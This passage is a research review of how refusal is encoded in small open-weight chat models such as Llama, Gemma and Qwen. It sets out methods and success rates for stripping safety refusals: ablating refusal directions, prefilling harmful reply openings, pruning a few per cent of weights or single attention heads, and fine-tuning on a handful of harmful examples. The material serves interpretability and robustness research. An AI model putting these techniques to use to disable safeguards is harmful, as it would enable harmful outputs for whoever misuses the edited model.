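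Removing almost any direction from a small cone is enough to stop most refusals. The directions in a cone are therefore not backups for one another, and they don't make refusal sturdier than Arditi and colleagues thought. They give an attacker more places to intervene. Only the independent directions suggest some redundancy, since some refusals continue after one is removed and stop when several are. But someone who can edit the weights can remove several directions almost as easily as one.

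All of those directions came from requests that a model should refuse on safety grounds. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal, including replies to incomplete questions, to requests beyond the model's abilities and to harmless requests that only sound dangerous. They calculated a direction for each category in Qwen 7B, Llama-3 8B and the slightly larger Gemma 2 9B.

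In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. But adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. For example, replies emphasised that the model was not human when the direction came from questions that treat it as a person, and were short expressions of confusion when it came from incomplete questions.

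Removal was much less uniform. Joad and colleagues removed each direction in turn and tested the models on a common pool of requests that the unedited models had refused. Removing any one of the eleven directions stopped between 14.1 and 39.1 per cent of the refusals in Llama-3 8B, and no more than 14.1 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 69.5 per cent in Llama, 81.1 per cent in Gemma and 87.1 per cent in Qwen.

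The researchers also report that removing the general safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals but left many other kinds in place. That is hard to reconcile with the result on the common pool, where removing the same direction stopped only 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals. The finding about the mixed direction is clearer. One direction can cover most kinds of refusal if the requests used to calculate it are varied enough.

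The refusal direction also depends partly on which harmless requests a researcher compares with the harmful ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study by Petrov in which harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones produced no working direction. The usual direction may therefore owe part of its effect to differences in topic, although the edit's effect on a model's replies is real whichever comparison produced it.

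Counting refusals as present or absent can hide some of this variety. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed individual components of the direction in Gemma 2 9B and sorted the replies into formal refusals, deflections and neither. Removing one component reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 75 per cent, but more than half of the lost refusals became deflections, in which the model changes the subject or reframes the request without refusing outright. A search for stock refusal phrases would miss these deflections and overstate the loss of protection.

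*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) measured how well a model's activations predict whether it will refuse. In Qwen models from 0.5B to 7B, a predictor that used the whole activation beat the best single direction by 0.06 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the whole activation was no better. The information that predicts refusal is thus more spread out in some models than in others, but even when many directions carry it, removing one can be enough to change the reply.

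### Small Llama models that resisted

*Refusal Structure Across Models*, an informal replication, tested Llama 3.2, Meta's later line of small models, which the original experiment did not include. It found that removing one direction had little effect on the 1B and 3B versions. The table gives the highest average compliance with harmful requests that removing any single direction produced.

| Model | Highest compliance after removing one direction |
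|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen-1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 80% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | about 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 15% |

The directions found at different layers pointed different ways in the two resistant Llama models, but agreed closely through the second half of the network in Llama-3.1-8B. The replication's explanation is that the small Llama models spread refusal over several directions. In its tests, they kept some of their refusals even when the edit removed several directions at once.

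The results for Llama-3.1-8B are a reason for caution about calling a model resistant. A direction from the best layer produced 79.5 per cent compliance, while one from the layer just before it produced 10 per cent. If the search had missed the best layer and those just after it, Llama-3.1-8B would have looked resistant too. Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised search might succeed on Llama-3.2-3B, where averaging failed, but they did not test that model.

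*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives some support to the resistance, although it studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model admits that it does not know the answer to a factual question. It tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on questions they could not answer correctly. When Kazei pushed the activations away from refusal just before the reply began, the Llama model answered only three of 15 questions it had previously declined. The same kind of push made Qwen3-1.7B give wrong answers to 77 per cent of the questions it had declined.

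Fifteen questions is a very small sample, and nobody has checked whether admitting ignorance and refusing to cause harm use the same direction. Gemma 2 2B also kept nearly all its admissions of ignorance under moderate pushes, although safety refusals in the earlier Gemma 2B were easy to remove. The evidence that Llama 3.2's safety refusals are harder to remove is therefore suggestive at best. If they are, architecture is probably not the cause, since Llama-3.1-8B has much the same architecture and lost its refusals.

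### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as danger. The difference matters because an edit that destroyed a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would be more drastic than one that stopped it from acting on the distinction.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They studied the activations of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks where the model's turn begins. The most useful cases were the models' mistakes, either harmful requests that they answered or harmless ones that they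 refused. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests that the model accepts.

They then calculated a harmfulness direction at the first of these points and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

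*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* concludes that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the judgement is unchanged, because a refusing model also tends to say "No". If the refusal direction simply makes negative replies more likely, the answer would stay "No" even if the judgement had changed. In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers said that the direction mostly encourages the model to output refusal words, and that whether models represent declining as anything more than that is an open question.

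When Chang and colleagues measured harmfulness at the last token of a request in their 1B models, the result depended mostly on which token that was in 71 of 75 pretraining runs. Some of what looks like a representation of harm may therefore reflect only how a request ends. This doesn't explain why adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers to the question about harm, but it means the direction is not a clean measure of what a model detects.

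*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers more direct evidence, from the chat version of Olmo 3 7B, that refusal can be removed without visible damage to a model's ability to judge right and wrong. Ablating the model's refusal direction cut its refusal rate from 0.25 to zero. Its score on a test of moral judgement barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73, and its activations still distinguished moral from neutral content perfectly. The starting rate was low, however, so there were few refusals to remove.

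Ai2 publishes checkpoints from throughout Olmo's training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also see when each direction appeared. The directions for moral content were almost complete by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them once without rebuilding them. The base model had only a weak precursor of the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.155. But Arditi and colleagues found that the directions from their chat models already separated harmful from harmless requests in the corresponding base models. Both findings are consistent with a model learning to tell these requests apart in pretraining and learning to use that distinction to refuse in post-training.

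Kazei's experiments suggest that this connection can be slight. On questions that Qwen3-1.7B had been getting wrong, the strongest push of its activations towards refusal made every reply open with the words the model uses to admit ignorance. Only 30 per cent of those replies were real admissions, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Starting the reply with the same words, without the push, produced real admissions at about the same rate. Pushing the other way left 93 per cent of correct answers correct. For this kind of refusal, the direction controls how the reply opens, and the rest depends on the opening and on what the model knows.

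### From "removable" to "not built in"

In the original experiment, an edit that took little compute removed most refusals from the six models between 2B and 8B and left their general ability about the same. This suggests that refusal was never an essential part of these models. Their safety did not depend on a lack of harmful knowledge either, since the edited models gave answers with harmful content, although the automatic judges did not check whether any instructions in those answers would work.

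Larger models have this weakness too. Without a system prompt, the edited 72B Qwen model gave harmful answers about as often as the 7B one. Llama-2 70B gave them somewhat less often than Llama-2 7B, but still to well over half of the requests. Size may change how many directions a model has for refusal, as the Qwen2.5 cones suggest, but editing a single direction still worked on the larger models.

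Refusal is not the only learned behaviour that can be controlled through one direction. Joad and colleagues point to earlier work that steered others in the same way, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction). If this kind of control proved that a behaviour was superficial, much of what a chat model learns would be superficial. Even a complex mechanism can be disabled at a single point. The stronger evidence that refusal is superficial is that removing the direction changes so little else.

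A model can often still recognize harmful requests after it has stopped refusing them. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal remained largely intact even after further training had taught a model to accept such requests. They used the signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which identified 75 per cent of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. This recognition could fairly be called built in, but it prevents nothing unless something acts on it, and a person who has removed a model's refusals has no reason to run the detector.

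A developer might try to make refusal harder to remove by connecting it to more of what the model recognises. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in Olmo 3 7B depends on a narrow signal of harm and bypasses most of the model's moral knowledge, but left open whether a broader connection would help. Llama-3.1-8B provides a little evidence that it would not. Its refusals appear to draw on moral content much more broadly, yet removing one direction still produced about 80 per cent compliance in the informal replication. An attacker only needs to find a point where the decision to refuse passes through a few directions, however much information went into that decision. Training could in principle remove such bottlenecks, and developers of tamper-resistant models have tried, but ordinary refusal training did not remove them in any of the 13 models.

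## Llama-2-7B-Chat: refusals held in the first words and a few per cent of the weights

Researchers have probably examined the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat more closely than those of any other small model. Meta gave it extensive safety training and published its weights in 2023. Researchers have bypassed its refusals by removing a direction from its activations, writing the first few words of its reply, deleting a small share of its weights, and training it briefly on new examples. Later studies extended this work to newer models.

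### How far into a reply the safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and the Gemma 7B chat model with their base models. They wanted to know which parts of a reply the safety training had changed. The KL divergence measures how far two models' probabilities for the next token differ:

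D = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the chat model's probability for the token w, q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the two models give every token the same probability, D is zero. Suppose there were only two possible first words, "Sorry" and "Sure". If the chat model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gave them 0.1 and 0.9, D would be about 1.76. If the probabilities at a later position were 0.6 and 0.4 for the chat model and 0.5 each for the base model, D would be 0.02.

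Qi and colleagues gave both models the same 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and calculated D at every token of the answer. D was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts much the same words as a model that never learned to refuse. The researchers call this shallow alignment.

Changing only how a model begins its answers is enough to make harmful answers rare. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If the first probability falls to 0.001, the answer almost never appears, even if the second stays at 0.9. But if a user supplies the first token, the rest of the answer follows with probability 0.9.

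Two experiments tested how much a refusal depends on its opening words. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. The base models had probably learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining usually goes on to decline. The researchers then started Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the beginning of a harmful answer. The model normally refused nearly all such requests, but it answered 42.1 per cent of them harmfully when given the first five tokens and 57.0 per cent when given the first 40. Its other answers were not harmful, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening.

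Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leaves this gap because it rarely covers replies that start harmfully. People who write example replies don't write ones that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for the text that would follow one.

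They therefore trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. To preserve the model's helpfulness, they also trained it on ordinary requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
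| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The extra training made the model only slightly less helpful. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8 per cent of the time before the training and 49.5 per cent afterwards. The training didn't change the model's size or architecture, so neither had forced its refusals to be so shallow.

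Newer models have the same weakness, and in one test they were much less safe than Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports an attack that starts a chat model's reply with harmful text. The attack worked 23.0 per cent of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, 85.9 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and 96.1 per cent on Qwen3-8B.

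### Why the opening gets most of the training

Training changes weights according to the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Bach and colleagues argue that the opening tokens of a reply produce the strongest gradients, because they depend on less preceding text and influence everything that follows. Gradients weaken further into the reply, so safety training only partly changes the model's behavior at later positions.

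To find the unfinished parts, they looked for tokens that were still more probable under the base model than under the chat model. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalising these tokens while Llama-3.1-8B generated its replies cut the success rate of four-token harmful starts from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. This is good evidence that later positions can be corrected, but it doesn't show that weak gradients caused the problem. The base model used to find the tokens was Llama-3.1 and the chat model was Llama-3, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

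*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, based on the tendency of language models to continue in line with what they have already written. After a refusing opening, even a base model usually continues the refusal, so the later words give training little to correct. This fits the experiment in which base models became almost harmless once their replies began with an apology. The explanation also doesn't depend on attention, so safety training should be shallow in a recurrent or hybrid model trained in the usual way too.

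Some training methods don't concentrate safety in the first words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before it replies. Safety training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision to help or refuse. A model's internal signal of harm also extends further into a reply than its refusals do. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal grew stronger as a harmful reply went on, but was clear only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

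### The weights that carry refusal

Four months before the work on shallow alignment appeared, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat that serve only refusal. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient and ignoring the sign, which estimates how much the model's error would change if the weight were set to zero. They scored the weights once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary helpful answers, then deleted those that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

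Deleting less than 3 per cent of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 per cent. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the intact model, a loss Wei and colleagues call mild. Deleting the top-scoring weights for refusal, including those also needed for ordinary answers, reduced accuracy to about 0.35, which they call drastic. The smaller loss isn't negligible, since a drop to 0.50 is about a third of the drop to 0.35.

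Their other method, which removes ranks from the weight matrices, did less damage. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, called ranks, each contributing to the layer's output along a single direction. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5 per cent, was enough to undo refusal. After one such edit, the model failed to refuse 71 per cent of plain harmful requests, while its accuracy was 0.58.

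The drop to 0.35 shows that refusal shares some machinery with general ability, but enough of it is separate that someone can remove the refusals and keep most of the ability. Wei and colleagues counted refusals with a phrase search, which may overstate the harm.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, removed whole neurons and channels instead of individual weights. They hypothesise that safety training teaches a model little more than to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, plus some standard ways to refuse. If so, a small part of the network should be enough for this behaviour. Removing 1.3 per cent of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the attack success rate from 18 to 84 per cent without a system prompt, but only from 3 to 19 per cent with one. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1.4 per cent raised it from 29 to 93 per cent without a system prompt and from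 2 to 80 per cent with one. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 points in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3.6 in Llama-3-8B.

A system prompt preserved many of Llama-2's refusals, as it did with the edit that removed a direction. The small number of units fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't prove that refusal is simple, and neither does the single direction.

### Attention heads and neurons

Other researchers have traced refusal to still smaller parts of the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat's attention layers contain 1,024 heads in total, each of which selects information from the text separately. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled a single head, with 0.006 per cent of the model's parameters, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 4 to 64 per cent. They chose that head separately for each request, but the rate also rose by about 60 points when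 they chose one head for a whole set of requests.

The effect depended on how the head was disabled. The large effect came from making it attend equally to all the preceding text, so that it could no longer pick out the important words. Shrinking the output of a head chosen for the whole set had almost no effect. A similar difference may explain why *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that switching off up to 20 "safety heads" removed at most one refusal from each of its Mistral, Llama-3 and Gemma models. Other heads may compensate for missing output from one head but not for misleading output.

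*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also concludes that a small subset of heads enforces refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds heads that suppress refusal in models that reason before they answer. Weakening 3 per cent of these heads restored refusals and cut harmful answers to below 10 per cent. A list of important heads is therefore of little use unless it also states what each head does and what effect a given change to it has.

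*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) is the widest comparison of neurons, covering 13 models from four families. Liu, Li and Wu measured how each neuron's activity changed between a harmful request and a slightly altered version of it. They multiplied that change by how strongly the neuron pushes the first word of the reply towards refusal or compliance. In Qwen3-4B they identified 50 of 350,208 neurons this way. Removing them changed the form of 80 per cent of the replies to 520 harmful requests, but only three replies contained harmful help. Most often, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical.

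But the same paper reports that removing 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance in a smaller test. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the smaller test, which used only short replies, counted warnings as compliance. The evidence that these neurons affect how the model words its refusals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they don't affect whether it refuses.

Liu and colleagues measured the gap between each model's scores for first words that begin a refusal and those that begin a compliant answer. Removing the neurons reduced this gap by 61 per cent in Qwen3-4B, by 39 per cent in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B or the Gemma 4 model they tested. They attribute the lack of effect in Gemma 2 to an extra normalisation step, which rescales a layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream.

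This is one of the few claims that a specific feature of the architecture protects refusal. If it is right, the protection works only against this kind of edit, because Joad and colleagues stopped 81 per cent of refusals in Gemma 2 9B by removing a direction. Among five Qwen models, the last layer's contribution to refusal varied between releases and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training recipe matters more than size.

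Researchers also disagree about what safety training changes. Zhou and colleagues put the base model's attention weights back into Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the model remained almost as safe. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its base model and found that all the larger changes from post-training were in the attention weights. Perhaps Meta's and Alibaba's training stored refusal in different parts of the network. If so, an edit designed for one family could fail on another even if the second is no safer.

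### Losing refusals through further training

Developers commonly download a model and train it further. In a census of public models, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 derivatives of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Some developers remove the refusals deliberately, while others want a model that is better at programming or customer service and may not notice that it has become less safe.

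In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on small sets of examples. Before this training, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 0.3 per cent of 330 requests, as judged by GPT-4. Training on ten harmful examples raised the rate to 50.0 per cent, and training on 50 raised it to 80.3 per cent. Training on 100 did not raise it further. In a separate test, ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience first raised the rate from zero to as much as 72.1 per cent.

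Harmless data also did damage, but less. The table combines results from several studies, so its numbers are comparable only within a row. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of general instructions with answers.

| Model and study | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues, 2023) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues, 2023) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
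| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues, 2024) | Summaries of chats | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues, 2024) | School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B (Qi and colleagues, 2024) | Summaries of chats | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B (Qi and colleagues, 2024) | School mathematics | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B (Li and Kim) | Dolly | 3% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Bach and colleagues) | Dolly | 1.4% | 25.5% |
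| Qwen2.5-7B (Bach and colleagues) | Dolly | 0.0% | 24.7% |

Bach and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly and measured a rate of 10.7 per cent afterwards. So newer models can lose refusals this way too, though how many they lose depends heavily on the data. Gemma 1.1 lost almost none in the 2024 tests, but other Gemma models may be less resistant. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same mathematics data, although harmful data did more damage.

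A few examples in a harmless dataset may cause much of the safety lost in fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how much they were likely to weaken safety. Training Llama and Qwen models on the 1,000 worst examples made attacks more successful, while training on the 1,000 best made the models safer than before.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless training can appear to lower or raise safety depending on the test and the judge. For example, a model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" may lose the ability to write any coherent reply. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on just 100 Alpaca examples, they measured an attack success rate of 94 per cent using a phrase search. The 2023 study, which used GPT-4 as the judge, reported 16.1 per cent after training on Alpaca. The training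 settings also differed, so the judge may explain only part of the gap.

### One weakness or three?

Shallow alignment explains much of the damage from further training. When Qi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and the attack success rate reached 87.9 per cent after six updates to the weights. Adding a penalty for changing those early predictions cut the final rate from 88.9 to 4.6 per cent. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) takes a related approach with Qwen2.5-7B, protecting a small set of words that distinguish the chat model's replies from the base model's.

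The version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had learned to recover from harmful openings kept more of its safety after further training on harmless examples, but training on harmful ones could still undo it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which further training got past defences that protect only the first words. This is possible because further training can alter any part of a reply.

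The small number of safety weights explains less about why further training removes refusals, because training can remove them even when those weights are frozen. Wei and colleagues froze up to 67 per cent of the weights, starting with those most important for safety. After training on 50 examples, the attack success rate still reached 85 per cent, compared with 91 per cent when nothing was frozen. They suspect that training creates new routes around the original mechanism.

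Li and Kim had more success by freezing their safety units and all the units that served both safety and general ability. After Alpaca training, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent without freezing. But they froze about 72 per cent of the units, so the result is weak evidence that the 1.3 per cent specific to safety made the difference. In Llama-3-8B, where they froze units only in the first 12 layers, the rate after Dolly training was still 23.6 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent without freezing.

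These are best understood as three weaknesses with a common origin. Pretraining has already given the model the ability to answer harmful requests and to continue a refusal, and safety training makes a fairly small change that selects between them. Each weakness nevertheless predicts something that the others don't:

- If refusal is shallow, a user can get harmful answers by controlling the opening, without changing any weights. Training the model to recover partway through a reply should fix most of this.
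- If refusal depends on few weights, someone can delete it without harmful examples or further training. This could be true even of a model that checks every word for harm, if the same few weights do the checking.
- If further training easily displaces refusal, a developer can lose it by accident. Spreading refusal over more words or more weights may slow the loss, but training can still change all of them.

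Deeper refusals trained into the model come with the download and work until someone changes the model. Freezing weights or penalising changes to the first words of a response helps developers who want to keep the refusals during fine-tuning, but anyone who wants to remove them can train without those restrictions.

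## The same safety data taught three ways to Llama, Gemma and Qwen

The experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat started from a model that Meta had already trained, so they could not show which part of the training made its refusals so easy to remove. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did the safety training themselves. They used three different methods to teach the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B (slightly above the 2B to 8B range) and Qwen3-8B to refuse, which produced nine models. No other experiment on models of this size comes as close to separating the effect of training from the effect of design.

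### Three ways to teach refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies, which are refusals when the request is harmful.

Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning works the same way, except that the example reply first explains why the request is safe or harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these explanations. The data came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) by Hu, Datla and colleagues, who suspected that chat models refuse by recognising surface features of a request. When they disabled attention heads that Llama-2-7B-Chat relied on for reasoning, the model's activations still distinguished safe from unsafe material almost perfectly.

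The third method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), is a form of preference training. It combines imitation of the better reply in each pair with a penalty for finding the worse one too likely. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, give a simple version of the formula:

loss = imitation loss − λ × log σ(Δ), where Δ = log p(better reply) − log p(worse reply)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the model assigns the two replies equal probability, Δ is 0, σ(Δ) is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69λ. If it assigns the better reply 20 times the probability of the other, the penalty falls to about 0.05λ. The full method compares odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities.

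Nguyen and colleagues aimed to change only the training method for each base model. Both kinds of fine-tuning used 20,000 examples: 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts about harmful subjects. ORPO needs preference pairs, so they built 11,179 from the BeaverTails prompts. They seem to have left out the ordinary instructions. If so, the ORPO models saw only safety examples, and almost three times as many as the other models. Only the comparison between the two kinds of fine-tuning is therefore a fair test of method alone.

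### What the nine models refused

The researchers measured attack success on two sets of prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The first set was 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The second was 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, made up of 60 harmful requests, each written plainly and in six disguised forms. The researchers measured over-refusal by searching for refusal phrases in the replies to 250 harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous. Lower is better in every column.

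| Model and training (Nguyen and colleagues) | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
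| Gemma, fine-tuning with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO produced the lowest attack success rates in all three models, although its lead over reasoning on StrongREJECT is within the margin of error for Qwen. ORPO's additional safety examples may account for much of this advantage.

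Adding reasoning helped a great deal on StrongREJECT but hardly at all on WildJailbreak. A model that reasons about a request can still reach the wrong conclusion. In one case, Llama classed a disguised request for misinformation as harmless creative writing in its written reasoning, then complied.

Plain fine-tuning caused the most over-refusal in every model. After it, Llama and Qwen refused about 60 per cent of the harmless prompts but still complied with more than a third of the disguised harmful ones. They seem to have learned to react to alarming words rather than to what the user wanted.

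### Finding the parts that produce a refusal

To see how the nine models produced their refusals, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful request and on a harmless one and recorded the activations. Then they ran the harmful request again, but at one layer they replaced its activation with the one from the harmless request. If the model moved towards compliance, that layer carried information that the refusal depended on. The size of the effect is

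effect = (patched − harmful) / (harmless − harmful)

Each term is the model's score for the most likely refusing word minus its score for the most likely complying word. Suppose this difference is 6 for the harmful request, −4 for the harmless one and 1 after patching. The effect is (1 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.5, so patching that layer moved the model halfway to compliance. A negative effect means patching made refusal stronger, so the original activation had been suppressing refusal. The researchers patched every layer, using 256 pairs of requests, and then individual attention heads and MLPs in the five layers with the largest effects.

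In all three models, the layers with the largest effects were late in the network, and the refusal directions produced by plain fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one produced by reasoning. The form of the replies might explain part of reasoning's difference in Gemma and Qwen, because their reasoning versions always wrote an assessment before they refused. But Llama's reasoning version often skipped the assessment when a request was plainly harmful, and its direction differed too.

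Reasoning also spread the refusal signal across more layers, though Nguyen and colleagues report this only for Llama and Qwen. In these models, the gap between harmful and harmless activations grew gradually through the network with reasoning, whereas with the other two methods it was widest in the middle-to-late layers and then narrowed. This spread may not make refusal harder to remove, because a single MLP near the end of the reasoning version of Llama still had an effect of 0.90. In Gemma and Qwen, the component with the largest effect after reasoning training was also an MLP, and it stayed among the top five however the researchers resampled the pairs of requests.

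The components that mattered most differed between models:

- In Llama, an attention head that held refusal back had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning (−0.33). Its effect shrank to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO, and MLPs became more important.
- In Gemma, plain fine-tuning and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over the components tested, from 0.24 to 0.47. Reasoning made it uneven.
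- In Qwen, MLPs dominated whichever method the researchers used.

The models also had different weak points. After plain fine-tuning, role-play worked on Llama 65 per cent of the time, while Qwen resisted role-play but remained vulnerable to requests in scrambled text. Even after ORPO, 18.3 per cent of requests with the vowels removed got through to Qwen. Nguyen and colleagues connect these weaknesses to the components responsible for refusal. That connection is tentative, because each rate comes from 60 prompts and Qwen may be more vulnerable to scrambled text because it is better at reading it.

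The experiment shows that training changes how a model refuses. Nobody tried to remove the refusals from these nine models, by ablation or by further training, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three methods makes refusal harder to remove.

### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a developer would want three things from safety training, and that none of their methods delivers all of them:

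- refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components
- safety that a developer can strengthen without reducing general ability
- refusals that a developer can correct with small, local edits

The first and last of these conflict almost by definition, because changing one component will not do much if refusal is spread evenly over many.

Whether safety could be strengthened without lowering exam scores depended more on the model than on the safety training method. The researchers added each model's refusal direction to its activations in increasing amounts and tested it on 200 MMLU exam questions. Scores for all three versions of Llama fell from between 28.5 and 35.5 per cent to between 0 and 4 per cent, while all three versions of Gemma stayed within a few points of their starting scores. Qwen's scores held up or fell depending on which layers the researchers changed. Llama is a poor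 test, however, because guessing would earn about 25 per cent, so its versions showed little knowledge even before the direction was added.

Gemma trained with ORPO came close to having all three properties. Its refusal was spread out and its exam scores were steady. Pushing its activations away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6 to 20.4 per cent, while attack success on WildJailbreak rose only from 3.2 to 4.0 per cent. The model failed on local edits, because changing one attention head did not reduce over-refusal. The researchers also criticise ORPO for over-refusal, but plain fine-tuning caused more of it in every model.

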